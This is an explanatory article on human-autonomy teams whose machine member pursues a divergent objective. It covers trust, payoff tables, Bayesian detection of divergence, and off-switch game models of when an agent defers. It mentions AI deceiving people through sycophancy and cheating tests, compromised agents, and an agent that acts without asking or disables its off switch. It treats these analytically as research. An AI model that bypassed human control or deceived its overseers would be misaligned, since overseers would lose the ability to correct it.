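# Human-autonomy teaming when the machine pursues its own objectives

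## What a human-autonomy team is and what it takes for granted

A human-autonomy team is a group in which at least one person and at least one autonomous machine depend on each other to complete a task. "Human-AI team" and "human-agent team" are sometimes used to mean much the same thing. Such teams are studied mainly in robotics, computer science and human factors (the study of how people work with technology), and the US military has been a primary sponsor, as Lyons, Sycara and colleagues note in *Human–Autonomy Teaming* (2021).

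In one widely used laboratory task, a team of three flies a remotely piloted aircraft over a series of targets and photographs them. The navigator plans the route and tells the pilot the speed and altitude limits for each leg. The pilot flies the aircraft. The photographer operates the camera and needs the aircraft at a suitable height and speed over each target to get a usable picture. People can fill all three roles, but in the human-autonomy version the pilot is software, which makes it the team's agent, meaning its machine member. In other teams, the agent may be a robot, a vehicle or a program with no body.

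All three members of this team are supposed to pursue good photographs of as many targets as possible. Suppose the pilot software's objective also includes a heavy penalty for burning fuel, and nobody told the other two members. When a target calls for a climb, the software's objective ranks staying level above climbing, contrary to the team's. This is an example of goal divergence, in which the agent acts on an objective that ranks the available actions differently from the human's or the team's. The two objectives need not be opposites. On most legs, the path that burns the least fuel may also be good for the photographs, and the divergence then has no visible effect until the aircraft reaches a target where the rankings differ.

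### Automation and autonomy

How far the software can act on its fuel penalty depends on how much it is allowed to decide. Lyons and colleagues distinguish automation from autonomy. Automation does a narrow job on terms that a designer or operator fixed beforehand, as when an autopilot holds a typed-in heading. It can be quite flexible within that job. Adaptive automation, for instance, may take over a task when sensors show that the operator is overloaded, but somebody set the threshold in advance. An autonomous machine has some authority to direct its own actions and some capacity to handle situations that its designers did not plan for. A software pilot that works out how to get from one target to the next, within the navigator's limits, has a degree of autonomy.

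Their example is a fighter pilot who uses an autopilot without hesitation but would recoil from flying a dangerous mission with a drone in place of a trusted human wingman. In both cases, the pilot's life depends on a sophisticated machine, but the pilot can easily check what the autopilot is doing and has to take it on faith that the wingman will help when needed.

Lyons and colleagues concede that the line between automation and autonomy is blurry, because machines are deterministic and the distinction "lies in the eye of the human beholder". They describe IMPACT, a US Air Force system through which one operator directs several unmanned vehicles. They count its software's reaction to an event as automation if the operator agreed to that reaction beforehand, and as autonomy if the software is reacting to a novel demand in a way nobody could specify beforehand. The same software can switch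 between the two several times in one mission.

Discretion is the useful part of the distinction for understanding goal divergence, because when a machine chooses among actions, its human partners have to guess what goal its choices serve. A fixed device can also serve someone else's purpose, but its user can learn what it does and plan around it.

### Roles, interdependence and a common goal

Most definitions set three conditions for a group that includes a machine to count as a team. In *Key Criteria and Challenges for Human-AI/Autonomy Teaming*, McNeese requires that members work interdependently, that they work toward a common goal, and that at least one agent has its own role and a significant degree of agency. Seventy-six empirical studies met his criteria. O'Neill, McNeese and colleagues (2022) define the field in nearly the same terms in their review, *Human–Autonomy Teaming*.

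The aircraft team easily meets the criterion for roles. It also has two kinds of interdependence, sequential and reciprocal, terms that Hughes and Habli (2026) borrow from the psychology of human teams in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* The navigator has to plan a leg before the pilot can fly it, so their dependence is sequential. The pilot and the photographer are reciprocally dependent because they keep adjusting to each other over the target.

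Lyons and colleagues also want the members to communicate, make their intentions known and have a shared mental model, which is knowledge that team members hold in common and use to predict what will happen next. It can cover the equipment, the task, the other members' strengths and weaknesses, and who depends on whom for what. A photographer who knows that the aircraft climbs slowly will ask for altitude early, and a pilot who knows what the photographer needs may start climbing before being asked. According to *AI-teaming* (Schmutz, Outland and colleagues, 2024), people in mixed teams typically report weaker shared mental models than people in all-human teams, although no study had yet linked the models quantitatively to a mixed team's performance. In the fuel example, the photographer could understand everything about the pilot except the pilot's goal.

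Researchers can identify roles and interdependence from the design of a task, but they usually just stipulate the common goal. Lyons and colleagues explicitly assume that the machine does its assigned task acceptably well and that the team takes its overall objectives from the organisation above it. Stipulating a common goal also affects which studies get reviewed. In *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) cut about 6,000 search results down to 133 studies, partly by requiring that humans and agents worked toward a shared goal. That requirement could have excluded an experiment in which the machine openly pursued a different goal. The US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) says more generally that most research on trust in teams and automation assumes a shared goal.

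Hughes and Habli's count is probably the most telling. They classified 54 experiments by the type of work the human and the AI did. None involved negotiation, which they define as parties in conflict trying to reach agreement, because no experiment had the human and the AI intentionally hold opposing views. They also ask at what level a goal has to be shared, which definitions rarely specify. The software pilot and the photographer both aim to complete the mission, but they differ on how much fuel one photograph is worth.

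### Trust and its bases

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Because this definition refers to the person's own goals, a machine with a different objective is a problem for trust even when it works perfectly. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), writing about people in organisations in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, instead define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party. Under both definitions, trust is different from reliance, which is behaviour. A photographer may distrust the pilot and still rely on it, because the aircraft has no other.

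Trust is calibrated when it matches what the agent can and will do. Too much trust leads people to rely on the machine where they should not, and too little leads them to ignore help they could use. Lee and See add that trust can be more or less specific. The photographer might sensibly trust the pilot to keep clear of terrain without trusting it to climb on request. Self-reported trust is a poor guide to calibration because, as *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) points out, users may misperceive how trustworthy a system is.

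There are two standard lists of what trust rests on. Mayer and colleagues give ability (skill in the matter at hand), benevolence (the belief that the other party has one's interests in mind) and integrity (the belief that it keeps to principles one finds acceptable). Lee and See adapt the idea to machines and give performance (what the system does and how reliably), process (how it works and whether that suits the situation) and purpose (why its designers built it and whether that fits the present use). Ability roughly corresponds to performance, integrity to process and benevolence to purpose.

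The aircraft might pass a target too low and ruin the picture because its altitude sensor reads 300 feet too high. The software tries to reach the right height and misses it. The photographer has learned something about its ability, or performance, and a technician can fix the problem. The aircraft might also fly too low with a working sensor, because the software is precisely holding the altitude that saves fuel. Its ability is intact, but the photographer no longer has reason to think it uses that ability in favour of the photographs, which is a matter of benevolence, or purpose. Better flying would not help and might make things worse, since a more skilful pilot would save fuel more consistently. If the software had also acknowledged the request to climb and then stayed level, the photographer would have reason to doubt its integrity as well.

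Researchers often sort the bases of trust into two broader kinds. Performance-based trust rests on reliability and competence, and relation-based trust rests on perceived sincerity, ethics and good will. There is some evidence that people trust machines less than humans in the second way but not the first. *My colleague is an AI! Trust differences between AI and human teammates* reports a study in which 127 people read about a hypothetical team that was about to gain a human or an AI member. They rated the AI as less trustworthy and felt less emotional trust in it, but their cognitive trust, which is based on judgements of competence and reliability, was no lower. The participants never worked with the AI, so the result concerns only their expectations.

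*Trust and Trustworthiness from Human-Centered Perspective in HRI* (2025), a review of research on human-robot interaction, found that in most studies, researchers assess trust with questions they wrote themselves, often a single rating. That rating could drop by the same amount after the sensor fault and after the fuel-saving pass, so a researcher couldn't tell from it which had happened.

### How researchers study such teams

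There is now enough research on trust in machine teammates to warrant its own review, *Trusting Autonomous Teammates in Human-AI Teams* (Duan, Flathmann and colleagues, 2025), published at CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction. The wider field of experiments on human-AI teams is young and covers some kinds of team much more than others. Hughes and Habli found 54 experiments, most of them from the last two years of their search, which ended in April 2025. The usual team is one human and one AI, and games are the most common setting. The AI advised in 32 experiments and managed people in only two. The human often had to accept or reject the AI's recommendation. A machine flying an aircraft with two people depending on it is therefore not typical, and results from AI advisers may not apply to it.

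In many experiments, a hidden person plays the machine teammate. These are called Wizard of Oz studies, after the man behind the curtain in the story. The experimenter tells participants that their teammate is an autonomous agent, and a trained assistant in another room plays the agent from a script. The script may limit the agent's vocabulary, fix the delay before each reply and set when it makes mistakes.

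Researchers use this method for practical reasons. Until recently, it has been hard to build software that can fly the mission and talk sensibly with two people, although some of the remotely piloted aircraft experiments did use a working program. A script also gives every participant nearly the same teammate, which a learning system might not. The method also lets researchers change what people believe about a teammate while the teammate stays human. In *What Happens When Humans Believe Their Teammate is an AI?* (2021), Musick and colleagues ran 46 all-human teams and led those in two conditions to believe that one or more teammates were autonomous agents. Schmutz and colleagues recount that participants said in interviews that the presence of an AI made it harder to communicate and to form a shared mental model. Because there was no AI, these difficulties came mostly from what participants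 believed.

To study goal divergence with this method, an experimenter can script a pilot that seems to put fuel before photographs, and learn a good deal about how people react to it. But because the pilot's objective exists only in the script, the study cannot show whether software with a real fuel penalty would behave that way, or how easy its behaviour would be to spot. The hidden human may also understand the situation in ways the imagined machine would not.

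### Whether a machine can be a teammate

Some researchers think it is a mistake to call people and machines a "team". In *Can Robots Be Teammates?*, Groom and Nass (2007) drew on research on human teams to describe what a member needs, including a shared goal, a shared mental model and a readiness to put the group's needs before one's own. They argued that robots lack humanlike mental models and a sense of self, so people would probably find them untrustworthy and reject them as teammates. They thought designers would do better to build robots that complement people than ones that imitate a human colleague.

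Evans, Robbins and Bryson (2023) make a more political objection in *Do We Collaborate With What We Design?* They argue that collaboration implies parties of similar standing, who can act on intentions and bear responsibility. A machine may have a lot of freedom in how it pursues its goals, but some human always chose those goals, and that human's interests may differ from those of the person working beside the machine. Calling the machine a co-worker hides the role and interests of whoever chose its goals, who in a workplace is likely to be the employer.

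The replies mostly appeal to how people behave. Lyons and colleagues cite a survey in which about a third of workers who used technology they considered intelligent regarded it as a teammate. They expect that when people depend heavily on a highly autonomous machine, cooperation will require them to attribute something like good will to it, since otherwise they would spend all their time checking on it. Schmutz and colleagues leave the question of full membership open and expect AI to take on at least some of a teammate's characteristics. They also think many of the "teammates" in existing experiments are better described as tools.

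These replies do not really answer Evans, Robbins and Bryson, who can accept that workers see machines as colleagues and object to their doing so. Treating teammate status as a matter of perception is also awkward because the model of "teammate-likeness" that Lyons and colleagues use includes perceived benevolence. A machine that people caught pursuing another objective would therefore, by definition, become less of a teammate.

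Goals can diverge whether or not the machine is a tool, because divergence requires only that the machine act on a ranking of its options, whatever the source of that ranking. If the software pilot is a tool, it has no goals of its own, but its designer and its operator do. The fuel penalty might be left over from a designer who tuned the software for long patrols, or it might be the deliberate choice of whoever pays for the fuel. The photographer's complaint would be with the designer in the first case and with whoever pays for the fuel in the second. Lyons and colleagues report Lee and See's view that people who credit automation with benevolence are really crediting its designer.

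The claim that a human always chose the machine's goals looks less secure for systems that learn. Lyons and colleagues describe agents in a cooperative spaceship game that learned to spin as they flew, possibly because the game registered collisions only at the centre of the ship. The designers had not chosen this behaviour. It was a harmless quirk in how the agents pursued their goal, and a human partner could still play alongside them.

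## How a machine teammate comes to pursue a different goal, and why it can look like an error

The National Academies committee argued that the usual assumption of a shared goal deserves checking, because goals can diverge in fast-changing or adversarial work. For instance, a squadron leader can make some decisions on the ground, but new information may bring broader strategic goals into conflict with other units' goals. An AI system may receive far more of that information than its human teammate, who may then distrust the system because it acts on information they cannot see, even though it performs well. The committee offers this as its own judgement and cites no experiment for it. When a machine does something odd, the act alone rarely shows whether the machine is broken, better informed or pursuing a different goal.

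In a hypothetical relief convoy taking supplies to a town after a flood, a human leader is responsible for the drivers and cargo, and a software agent chooses the roads. The agent sends the convoy over an exposed mountain road, although a slower, more sheltered valley road is open. The leader will probably assume that the agent has made a mistake. It may have, but there are at least six ways it could be working correctly towards something the leader does not want.

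### Six routes to a different goal

The designers may have specified the objective wrongly. Travel time is easier to log than danger, so developers may score a route planner mainly on hours saved. The planner will then give up safety for speed, including on roads where the leader never would, even though nothing in the software has failed.

The agent may also have different information or a longer time horizon. Suppose it has a forecast that landslides will close the valley road by noon. If it and the leader give safety and speed the same weight, they disagree only about the facts, and the leader would presumably also take the mountain road after seeing the forecast. The National Academies committee describes the result of such a mismatch as misaligned goals, which uses the word "goal" somewhat loosely. A difference in time horizon is harder to resolve through discussion. An agent planning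 for the next ten deliveries might risk this convoy to get the trucks back by nightfall, and a leader responsible only for today's drivers could know this and still object.

Sometimes the goal changes during the task. Halfway to the town, the leader takes injured people aboard and now wants the smoothest and safest road, but the agent's objective is out of date and it is still planning for a cargo of flour. The committee expects this in complex work under time pressure, where team members may have to replace their initial goals quickly. It also warns about concept drift, in which the current situation no longer resembles the ones a system trained on. A planner that learned its hazard scores in summer may misjudge the roads in winter. Its estimates are then wrong, rather than its objective, but the leader sees much the same behaviour.

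An agent can have duties to someone other than the person it works beside. Chiou and Lee, in *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems*, are developing criteria for "responsivity", the ability to anticipate and provide useful responses in varied situations. One of their five criteria is that the machine should put shared goals, such as a commander's, above its human partner's local goals when the two conflict. They suggest that it could also state how confident it is that it is serving the shared goals. The criteria began as a list of 15 issues compiled by the project's own experts, and Chiou and Lee plan to turn them into a rubric and test it with participants. Under this criterion, if the commander needs the trucks for another town tonight, the agent should favour the fast road even if the convoy leader disagrees. It would then depart from the leader's objective but keep to the commander's,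 so whether its goal is divergent depends on whose goal counts as the team's. The same question arises when the agent serves an employer or follows the law, as when a vehicle keeps to a speed limit that its passenger wants to break. Machines that refuse orders are a related case, with separate formal models.

A learning system can pick up an objective in training that nobody wrote down. If developers train the planner on how highly leaders rate its proposals, it may learn to propose routes that look good on a screen. In *Faulty Tools or Disruptive Teammates?*, a theoretical paper on conflict between people and AI, Matthews, Cumings and colleagues (2026) note that modern systems can deceive people to achieve their goals, through manipulation, sycophancy and cheating on tests. They conclude that people may sometimes see an AI as putting its own aims above the operator's, but they do not develop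 the idea.

Finally, an attacker may have taken over the planner. It is then a compromised agent, working against its own team, and the mountain road may lead to an ambush. The National Academies committee mentions hacking only as one reason to mistrust a system. It adds a working hypothesis that actively suspecting a teammate is a different mode of thought from looking for reasons to trust it, and that people may switch between the two. Studies of highly reliable automation that eventually fails give this some support. After the failure, participants' trust tends to split into two clusters, which differences in their general readiness to trust do not explain well. If the committee is right, a questionnaire that measures trust on a single scale from low to high could miss the switch.

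### Telling a different goal from a fault or a disagreement

The software pilot had the right goal, but its faulty altitude sensor kept it from achieving that goal. An agent that disagrees with its leader only about means also has the right goal, but it believes a different method will achieve it. To distinguish both cases from goal divergence, suppose engineers repaired every fault and the leader and the agent then shared everything they knew. If the agent would still choose the mountain road, its objective ranks the roads differently from the leader's.

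Nobody can run this test during a mission, but it shows which remedy would work. Repair fixes a malfunction, and sharing information resolves most disagreements about means. If the agent is pursuing a different objective, neither will change it, so somebody has to rewrite the objective, overrule the agent, or negotiate with the party whose interests it serves.

A badly specified objective can be fixed by editing the code, like any other bug, but it leads to different predictions about the agent's behavior than a faulty sensor does. A faulty sensor pushes the agent's choices in whatever direction the sensor errs, and some of those choices will be bad for everyone. With the wrong objective, the bad choices follow a pattern, because they all gain something that the objective counts. If the planner's supposed mistakes always save time, the leader has a reason to ask what its developers scored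 it on.

### Coordination and cooperation

The National Academies committee distinguishes coordination, which means timing and arranging joint decisions, from cooperation, which means negotiating and aligning individual goals where they differ from the joint goal. Cooperation shows most clearly when a member gives something up for the team. To tell which of the two a task requires, the committee recommends drawing the task's situation structure, a table of each party's choices and how each outcome depends on what both choose. The committee takes this idea from a 2021 article by Chiou and John D. Lee, who also co-wrote Lee and See.

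Suppose the leader now drives one truck and the agent drives another. Each picks a road without knowing the other's choice, and they can help each other only if they meet. Each cell of the table lists the leader's payoff first, then the agent's, which is its score on its own objective. The payoffs are illustrative.

| Shared interests | Agent takes the valley road | Agent takes the mountain road |
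|---|---|---|
| **Leader takes the valley road** | 4, 4 | 1, 1 |
| **Leader takes the mountain road** | 1, 1 | 4, 4 |

Both trucks can take either road as long as they take the same one, so there is nothing to negotiate and one radio message is enough to coordinate them. If they end up on different roads, somebody misheard the message.

Now suppose both trucks are on the same road and come to a series of narrow passes. At each pass, a driver can either wait and cover the other truck or drive on and save time. The agent's objective includes only its own truck's progress, and the leader also has a schedule to keep.

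| Mixed interests | Agent waits | Agent drives on |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader waits** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Leader drives on** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Each side scores higher by driving on, whatever the other does. If the agent waits, the leader gets 4 by driving on and 3 by waiting. If the agent drives on, the leader gets 2 by driving on and 1 by waiting. Yet both score lower when both drive on than when both wait. Promising by radio to wait doesn't solve this, because each side would score higher by breaking its promise. To know what score to expect from waiting, the leader has to judge whether the agent will actually wait.

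If a leader believes that a truck shares the team's interests, the leader will assume that a truck that fails to wait has missed the message. The leader will naturally respond by sending clearer messages, but a truck pursuing a different goal will keep driving past.

Situation structures may also explain some puzzling results about trust. Several experiments found that calibrated trust, which researchers often treat as a condition for good joint performance, was not enough on its own. Chiou and John Lee, in a passage the committee quotes, write that calibration does not matter when the person's performance and the automation's are highly correlated. It can also make sense to rely on a machine that does a task worse than the person would, if that frees the person for something more important.

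The approach comes from interdependence theory, a branch of social psychology that classifies situations by how people's outcomes depend on one another. *Toward Interactional Trust for Humans and Automation* uses the theory to identify which one-to-one interactions with a machine require trust. But a payoff table does not determine what people will do. In *Committing to interdependence*, measures from the theory captured people's overtrust better than game theory's rational or normative reasoning did, in data from a competition and in an experiment.

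The best evidence on when trust matters comes from people playing against people. Balliet and Van Lange (2012), in *Trust, Conflict, and Cooperation*, pooled 212 results from social dilemmas, games in which each player gains by refusing to cooperate but all do worse if everyone refuses. The table of waiting trucks is one such game, the prisoner's dilemma. To measure how sharply interests conflict in a prisoner's dilemma, they used an index from earlier work:

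K = (R − P) / (T − S)

R is each player's payoff when both cooperate, and P is each player's payoff when both refuse. T is the payoff for refusing while the other cooperates, and S is the payoff for cooperating while the other refuses. For the waiting trucks, K is (3 − 2) / (4 − 1), or 0.33. If the payoff for waiting together rose to 4 and the payoff for driving on alone rose to 5, K would be (4 − 2) / (5 − 1), or 0.5. That would be a milder conflict, and a K of 1 would mean no conflict.

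Players who expected their partner to cooperate were much more likely to cooperate themselves. The overall correlation was 0.58, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. It was 0.65 in studies with an index of 0.33, where the conflict was sharper, and 0.45 in studies with an index of 0.5. A general disposition to trust other people predicted cooperation less well, with a correlation of 0.26. The degree of conflict had no statistically significant effect on this second correlation, though only 25 studies allowed the comparison.

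These are correlations, and players' choices could be shaping their expectations. Players might assume that others will choose as they do, or might adjust their expectations afterwards to excuse a selfish choice. Balliet and Van Lange reply that it made no difference whether researchers asked about expectations before or after the choice, and that cooperation changed in experiments that manipulated expectations. They still regard the exact mechanism as open.

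The result is also harder to apply to machines because the meta-analysis included only games in which the players had the same information about the payoffs, faced the same payoffs and chose simultaneously. The convoy leader does not know the agent's payoffs, so the result applies better to a leader who already realises that the agent's objective conflicts with hers than to one who has yet to find out.

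### Two roads and an inference

In this invented example, each road has a safety score and a speed score, both from 0 to 1. The leader gives safety a weight of 0.8 and speed 0.2, while the agent's objective has a weight of 0.4 for safety and 0.6 for speed. A road's value to either of them is the sum of its two scores, each multiplied by its weight.

| | Safety | Speed | Value to the leader | Value to the agent |
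|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Route A (mountain)** | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.42 | 0.66 |
| **Route B (valley)** | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.72 | 0.56 |

The leader prefers road B, but the agent's objective ranks road A higher. For these two roads, the ranking flips when the weight on safety passes 0.5. An agent with a safety weight of 0.55 would therefore also choose B, even though its priorities are quite different from the leader's.

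The leader sees the agent choose A and has to work out why. Suppose a well-meaning agent, one with the leader's own weights, picks A by mistake 10% of the time, and a divergent agent picks it 90% of the time. A divergent agent is then nine times as likely to choose A, so by Bayes' rule each such choice multiplies the odds that the agent is divergent by nine. If the leader starts out thinking there is a 10% chance of divergence, the odds are 1 to 9. One choice of A makes them even, and a second makes them 9 to 1.

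| Times the agent has chosen A | Chance of divergence, starting from 10% | Chance of divergence, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1% |
| 1 | 50% | 8% |
| 2 | 90% | 45% |
| 3 | 99% | 88% |

A leader who starts with a 1% estimate that the agent is divergent should still think, after one deviation, that it probably made an error. Her reasoning would be correct even if the agent were divergent. She needs three deviations to become as confident of divergence as a more suspicious leader is after two, and each deviation sends drivers over the mountain. Her conclusion depends heavily on the starting estimate, and a leader with a new kind of agent has little evidence on which to base it.

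The calculation also assumes that a well-meaning agent's mistakes are independent of one another, but many faults persist. A planner that shares the leader's priorities but has an old hazard map showing the mountain road as safe will keep choosing A. Suppose the leader gives a 10% chance to divergence, 10% to a lasting fault of this kind and 80% to a sound agent that occasionally slips. If the faulty agent also picks A 90% of the time, two deviations raise the chance of divergence to about 48%, and no number of further deviations can raise it past 50%. Repetition makes random slips an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't distinguish a bad map from a different goal. To tell these apart, the leader needs a choice that the two planners would make differently, such as one between a safer road and a faster road that the old map shows correctly. A planner whose only fault is its map will take the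 safer road, while one that overvalues speed will take the faster one.

Most trips offer no such choice. If one road is both safer and faster than the other, the well-meaning agent and the divergent agent will both take it about 90% of the time. Each such trip multiplies the odds by roughly one, so after a hundred of them a leader whose estimate started at 10% should still be at about 10%. In practice she would probably feel much more confident by then, even though she has learned a good deal about the agent's competence and almost nothing about its priorities.

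She needs what social psychologists call a strain test, a situation in which the helper has to give something up to help. The National Academies committee notes that a teammate who helps anyway strengthens trust, and the arithmetic supports this. If the agent chooses B over A, the odds of divergence fall by a factor of nine, which lowers the probability from 10% to about 1%. The test works only if the agent behaves the same way whether or not the choice matters to somebody watching. An attacker who controls the planner could have it choose B until the day of the ambush.

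### Whether people see a tool or a teammate

Matthews and colleagues propose that people's reaction to a machine that surprises them depends on their mental model of it, meaning their understanding of what it is and how it works. People who see it as an advanced tool expect it to make few errors, and they treat a disagreement with it as a technical matter to be resolved by examining the data and the method. Others see it as something like a human teammate, with beliefs and intentions. They are more likely to explain the disagreement by the machine's motives, and to feel that it is being unsupportive or taking over a person's role. For example, a delivery driver who sees an AI manager as a tool would blame its bad advice on poor design. A disaffected driver who sees it as a teammate might suspect that it was trying to make him commit an error, to give the company a pretext for firing him.

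According to the theory, when people see the machine as a tool, disputes with it depend on performance-based trust, and explaining its method can settle them. When people see it as a teammate, disputes also involve relation-based trust, so they have to believe that the machine is arguing in good faith. A voice or a humanoid body encourages the teammate model and numerical displays encourage the tool model, though people also differ in how readily they treat machines as human. Under either model, people who like the machine should trust it more and clash with it less than people who dislike it.

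Matthews and colleagues cite Balliet and Van Lange to argue that perceived benevolence should matter most where human and machine interests conflict. They call this plausible but acknowledge that no study has tested it with people and machines. They also observe that the question hardly arose before because nobody suspected ordinary automation of self-interest.

An experiment from their own project shows how the theory might work. In an immersive simulation, participants and a robot each assessed urban scenes for signs of threat, and the robot disagreed with them in most scenes. Some participants could question the robot in a scripted dialogue and hear its reasons. In one condition they also heard its "inner speech", the process of reaching its view spoken aloud. Control groups received only a single message about how the robot worked or a statement of its good intentions. Dialogue and inner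 speech both harmed the collaboration, although the researchers had expected them to increase trust and willingness to compromise. They suggest that the talking led participants to see the robot as an obstructive teammate, while the control groups saw it as a fallible tool and made allowances.

The robot in this study had no goal of its own. If the explanation is right, people can attribute ill will to a machine that merely disagrees with them, and a humanlike manner makes this more likely. But Matthews and colleagues proposed the explanation after seeing the results, and only as a possibility. Participants may instead have grown tired of a robot that argued with them in scene after scene. Other studies found that inner speech raised trust and cooperation when a robot received conflicting instructions. In an air traffic control simulation, people were more willing to accept advice from agents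 that were more humanlike and lower in rank.

The theory can accommodate all of these findings, which is something of a weakness. Whether humanlike talk helps or hurts, the result can be attributed to how favourably people pictured the teammate. A study could count against the theory only if it measured the mental model, the attitude and the kind of trust separately, and Matthews and colleagues admit that the instruments are not ready. No standard scale separates performance-based from relation-based trust, and people have limited awareness of their own mental models. Evidence is lacking for the theory's most distinctive claim, that a humanlike mental model changes how people reason and what they argue about. The causal order is also uncertain, since people might come to see a machine as a teammate because it argues in stories. Much of the supporting research comes from military and security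 settings.

The more serious limit for goal divergence is that Matthews and colleagues consider only teams with well-defined high-level goals and explicitly exclude AI systems that scheme to avoid human control and oversight. They study reasonable disagreements, in which both sides want the task done but differ over what the evidence means. Applying their theory to an agent with a different objective is an extrapolation, and one of its remedies does not work for such an agent.

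That remedy comes from the Brunswik Lens Model, which compares the weight a judge gives each cue with how well the cue actually predicts the outcome. Two judges looking for phishing emails might agree that spelling errors are a sign of fraud but disagree about how strong a sign. They can average their weights and check whether the average predicts better, because some of the emails really are fraudulent. The convoy leader and the agent could also average their safety weights of 0.8 and 0.4 to get 0.6, and at that weight the leader's preferred route, B, scores higher, by 0.64 to 0.54. But they couldn't use records of past trips to check whether 0.6 is the correct weight for her drivers' safety, because that depends on who has the authority to set it.

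The two mental models also lead to different mistakes. A leader who sees the agent as a tool in effect assumes a low chance that its goal differs, such as the 1% in the example, so she will keep checking maps and sensors through several bad trips even when the goal is the cause. A leader who sees it as a teammate may suspect its motives after the first trip, and she will be wrong if the map was at fault. Even if she is right that its goal differs, she may be wrong to infer ill will, because the planner's weights, like the aircraft's fuel penalty, may be left over from another job.

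## Formal models of when a machine should obey, refuse or defer

An order is an imperfect record of what a person wants, so a machine that departs from one is not necessarily faulty or pursuing a different goal. The convoy leader might name the wrong road by a slip of the tongue, or send the trucks into the valley at eight and lose radio contact before the river covers the road at ten. In the second case, an agent that turned back would disobey her order but serve her goal. Researchers have proposed several formal models of when a machine should follow an order, act on its own judgement or ask.

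### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) presents the best-known model. A robot considering an action moves first. It can act at once, bypassing human control; switch itself off; or announce the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot aims to maximise the human's utility, a number for how good an outcome is for her. She knows the action's utility, but she cannot fully write down her preferences, so the robot has only a probabilistic estimate of that utility.

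Suppose the convoy agent proposes the mountain road, which it estimates is worth +10 to the leader with probability 0.6 and -10 with probability 0.4.

| Agent's move | Calculation | Expected value to the leader |
|---|---|---|
| Take the road at once | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (-10) | 2 |
| Stop | 0 | 0 |
| Ask a leader who never errs | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 | 6 |

Asking is the robot's best option because a leader who makes no mistakes rejects the road only when taking it would be bad for her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human is rational, asking is never worse than the alternatives, whatever the robot's estimate of the action's value. It is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

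Real leaders make mistakes. If this one judges wrongly with probability e, she sometimes blocks a good road and sometimes approves a bad one, and asking her is worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 - e) - 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 - 10e

Deferring beats acting at once only while e is below 0.4, which is how often the agent would be wrong if it acted. When the possible gain and loss are equal, as here, an agent inclined to act should defer only as long as the human errs less often than it would. An agent that was 90% sure of the road should stop asking once her error rate reached 10%, and one that was completely sure would have no reason to ask anyone who ever made mistakes. Not deferring is sometimes sensible, as in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer its passenger an off switch.

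*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) gives a more general formula in which the two kinds of mistake can have different probabilities. If the leader blocks good roads with probability f and approves bad ones with probability g, asking her is worth 6 - 6f - 4g. If she approves everything (f = 0, g = 1), the value falls to 2, the same as having no leader. If she blocks half the good roads and all the bad ones (f = 0.5, g = 0), the value is 3, so she is still worth asking.

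In an earlier version of the off-switch game, a human who errs behaves as if she were trying to minimise her own utility. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, find this counterintuitive. In their model, the human has trouble telling apart options of similar value, so she errs mostly when little is at stake. The robot uses real machine-learning models to learn her preferences from her past choices. As in earlier work, it leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about her utility.

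### What the result depends on

Deference also requires the robot to share the human's objective. Suppose instead that the robot's own objective scores the mountain road at +10, whatever the road means for the leader. It expects a faultless leader to approve the road 60% of the time, so asking is worth 6 and acting is worth 10. The robot will not ask, and improving the leader's judgment would not change that, because her veto carries no information about how well the road serves the robot's objective.

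This limits what the game can show about goal divergence. The game applies to an agent whose final aim is to serve the leader's interests but that is unsure what they are. An agent that is certain of a badly specified objective, or that serves somebody else, lacks that reason to accept correction.

For the robot to defer, the human must also be its only source of information about her preferences. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with another source might disable its off switch, learn what it needed and then decide. *The Veto Variable* (2026) lists the absence of another source as a third condition for deference. The other two are that the robot's uncertainty is well calibrated and that the human's interventions are sufficiently rational.

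The original game has no penalty for asking. If each question reduced the leader's utility by 1 unit through lost time, asking would beat acting only while her error rate was below 0.3. If it reduced her utility by more than 4, asking even a faultless leader would not be worthwhile. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) includes separate penalties for the machine's asking and the human's overseeing. Designers also can't make a robot safe just by making it as uncertain as possible, because a robot with no information about what its user wants has no basis for choosing which action to propose. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and excess uncertainty reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from.

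The human in the original game knows everything the robot knows, which is rarely true of a convoy leader. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its example, an agent has code for deleting some files. Only the user knows which version of the operating system she has, and only the agent knows whether the code is old or new. The four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

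| Value of running the code | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| **Version 1.0** | +3 | -5 |
| **Version 2.0** | -1 | +5 |

If the agent always asks, a user with version 1.0 should refuse, because running the code would be worth -1 on average. A user with version 2.0 should agree. The average result is (-1 + 5) / 4, or 1. If the agent runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to (3 - 1 + 0 + 5) / 4, or 1.75, because the user with version 1.0 no longer has to refuse harmless code for fear of a crash.

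An agent that shares its user's goal exactly should therefore sometimes act without asking, even if she is perfectly rational. Garber and colleagues also found games in which giving the human more information makes the best agent defer less. But if the agent can tell her everything it has observed, it can always leave the decision to her without loss. In the example, the average would rise to 2 if the agent could tell her, in one message, whether the code was old or new.

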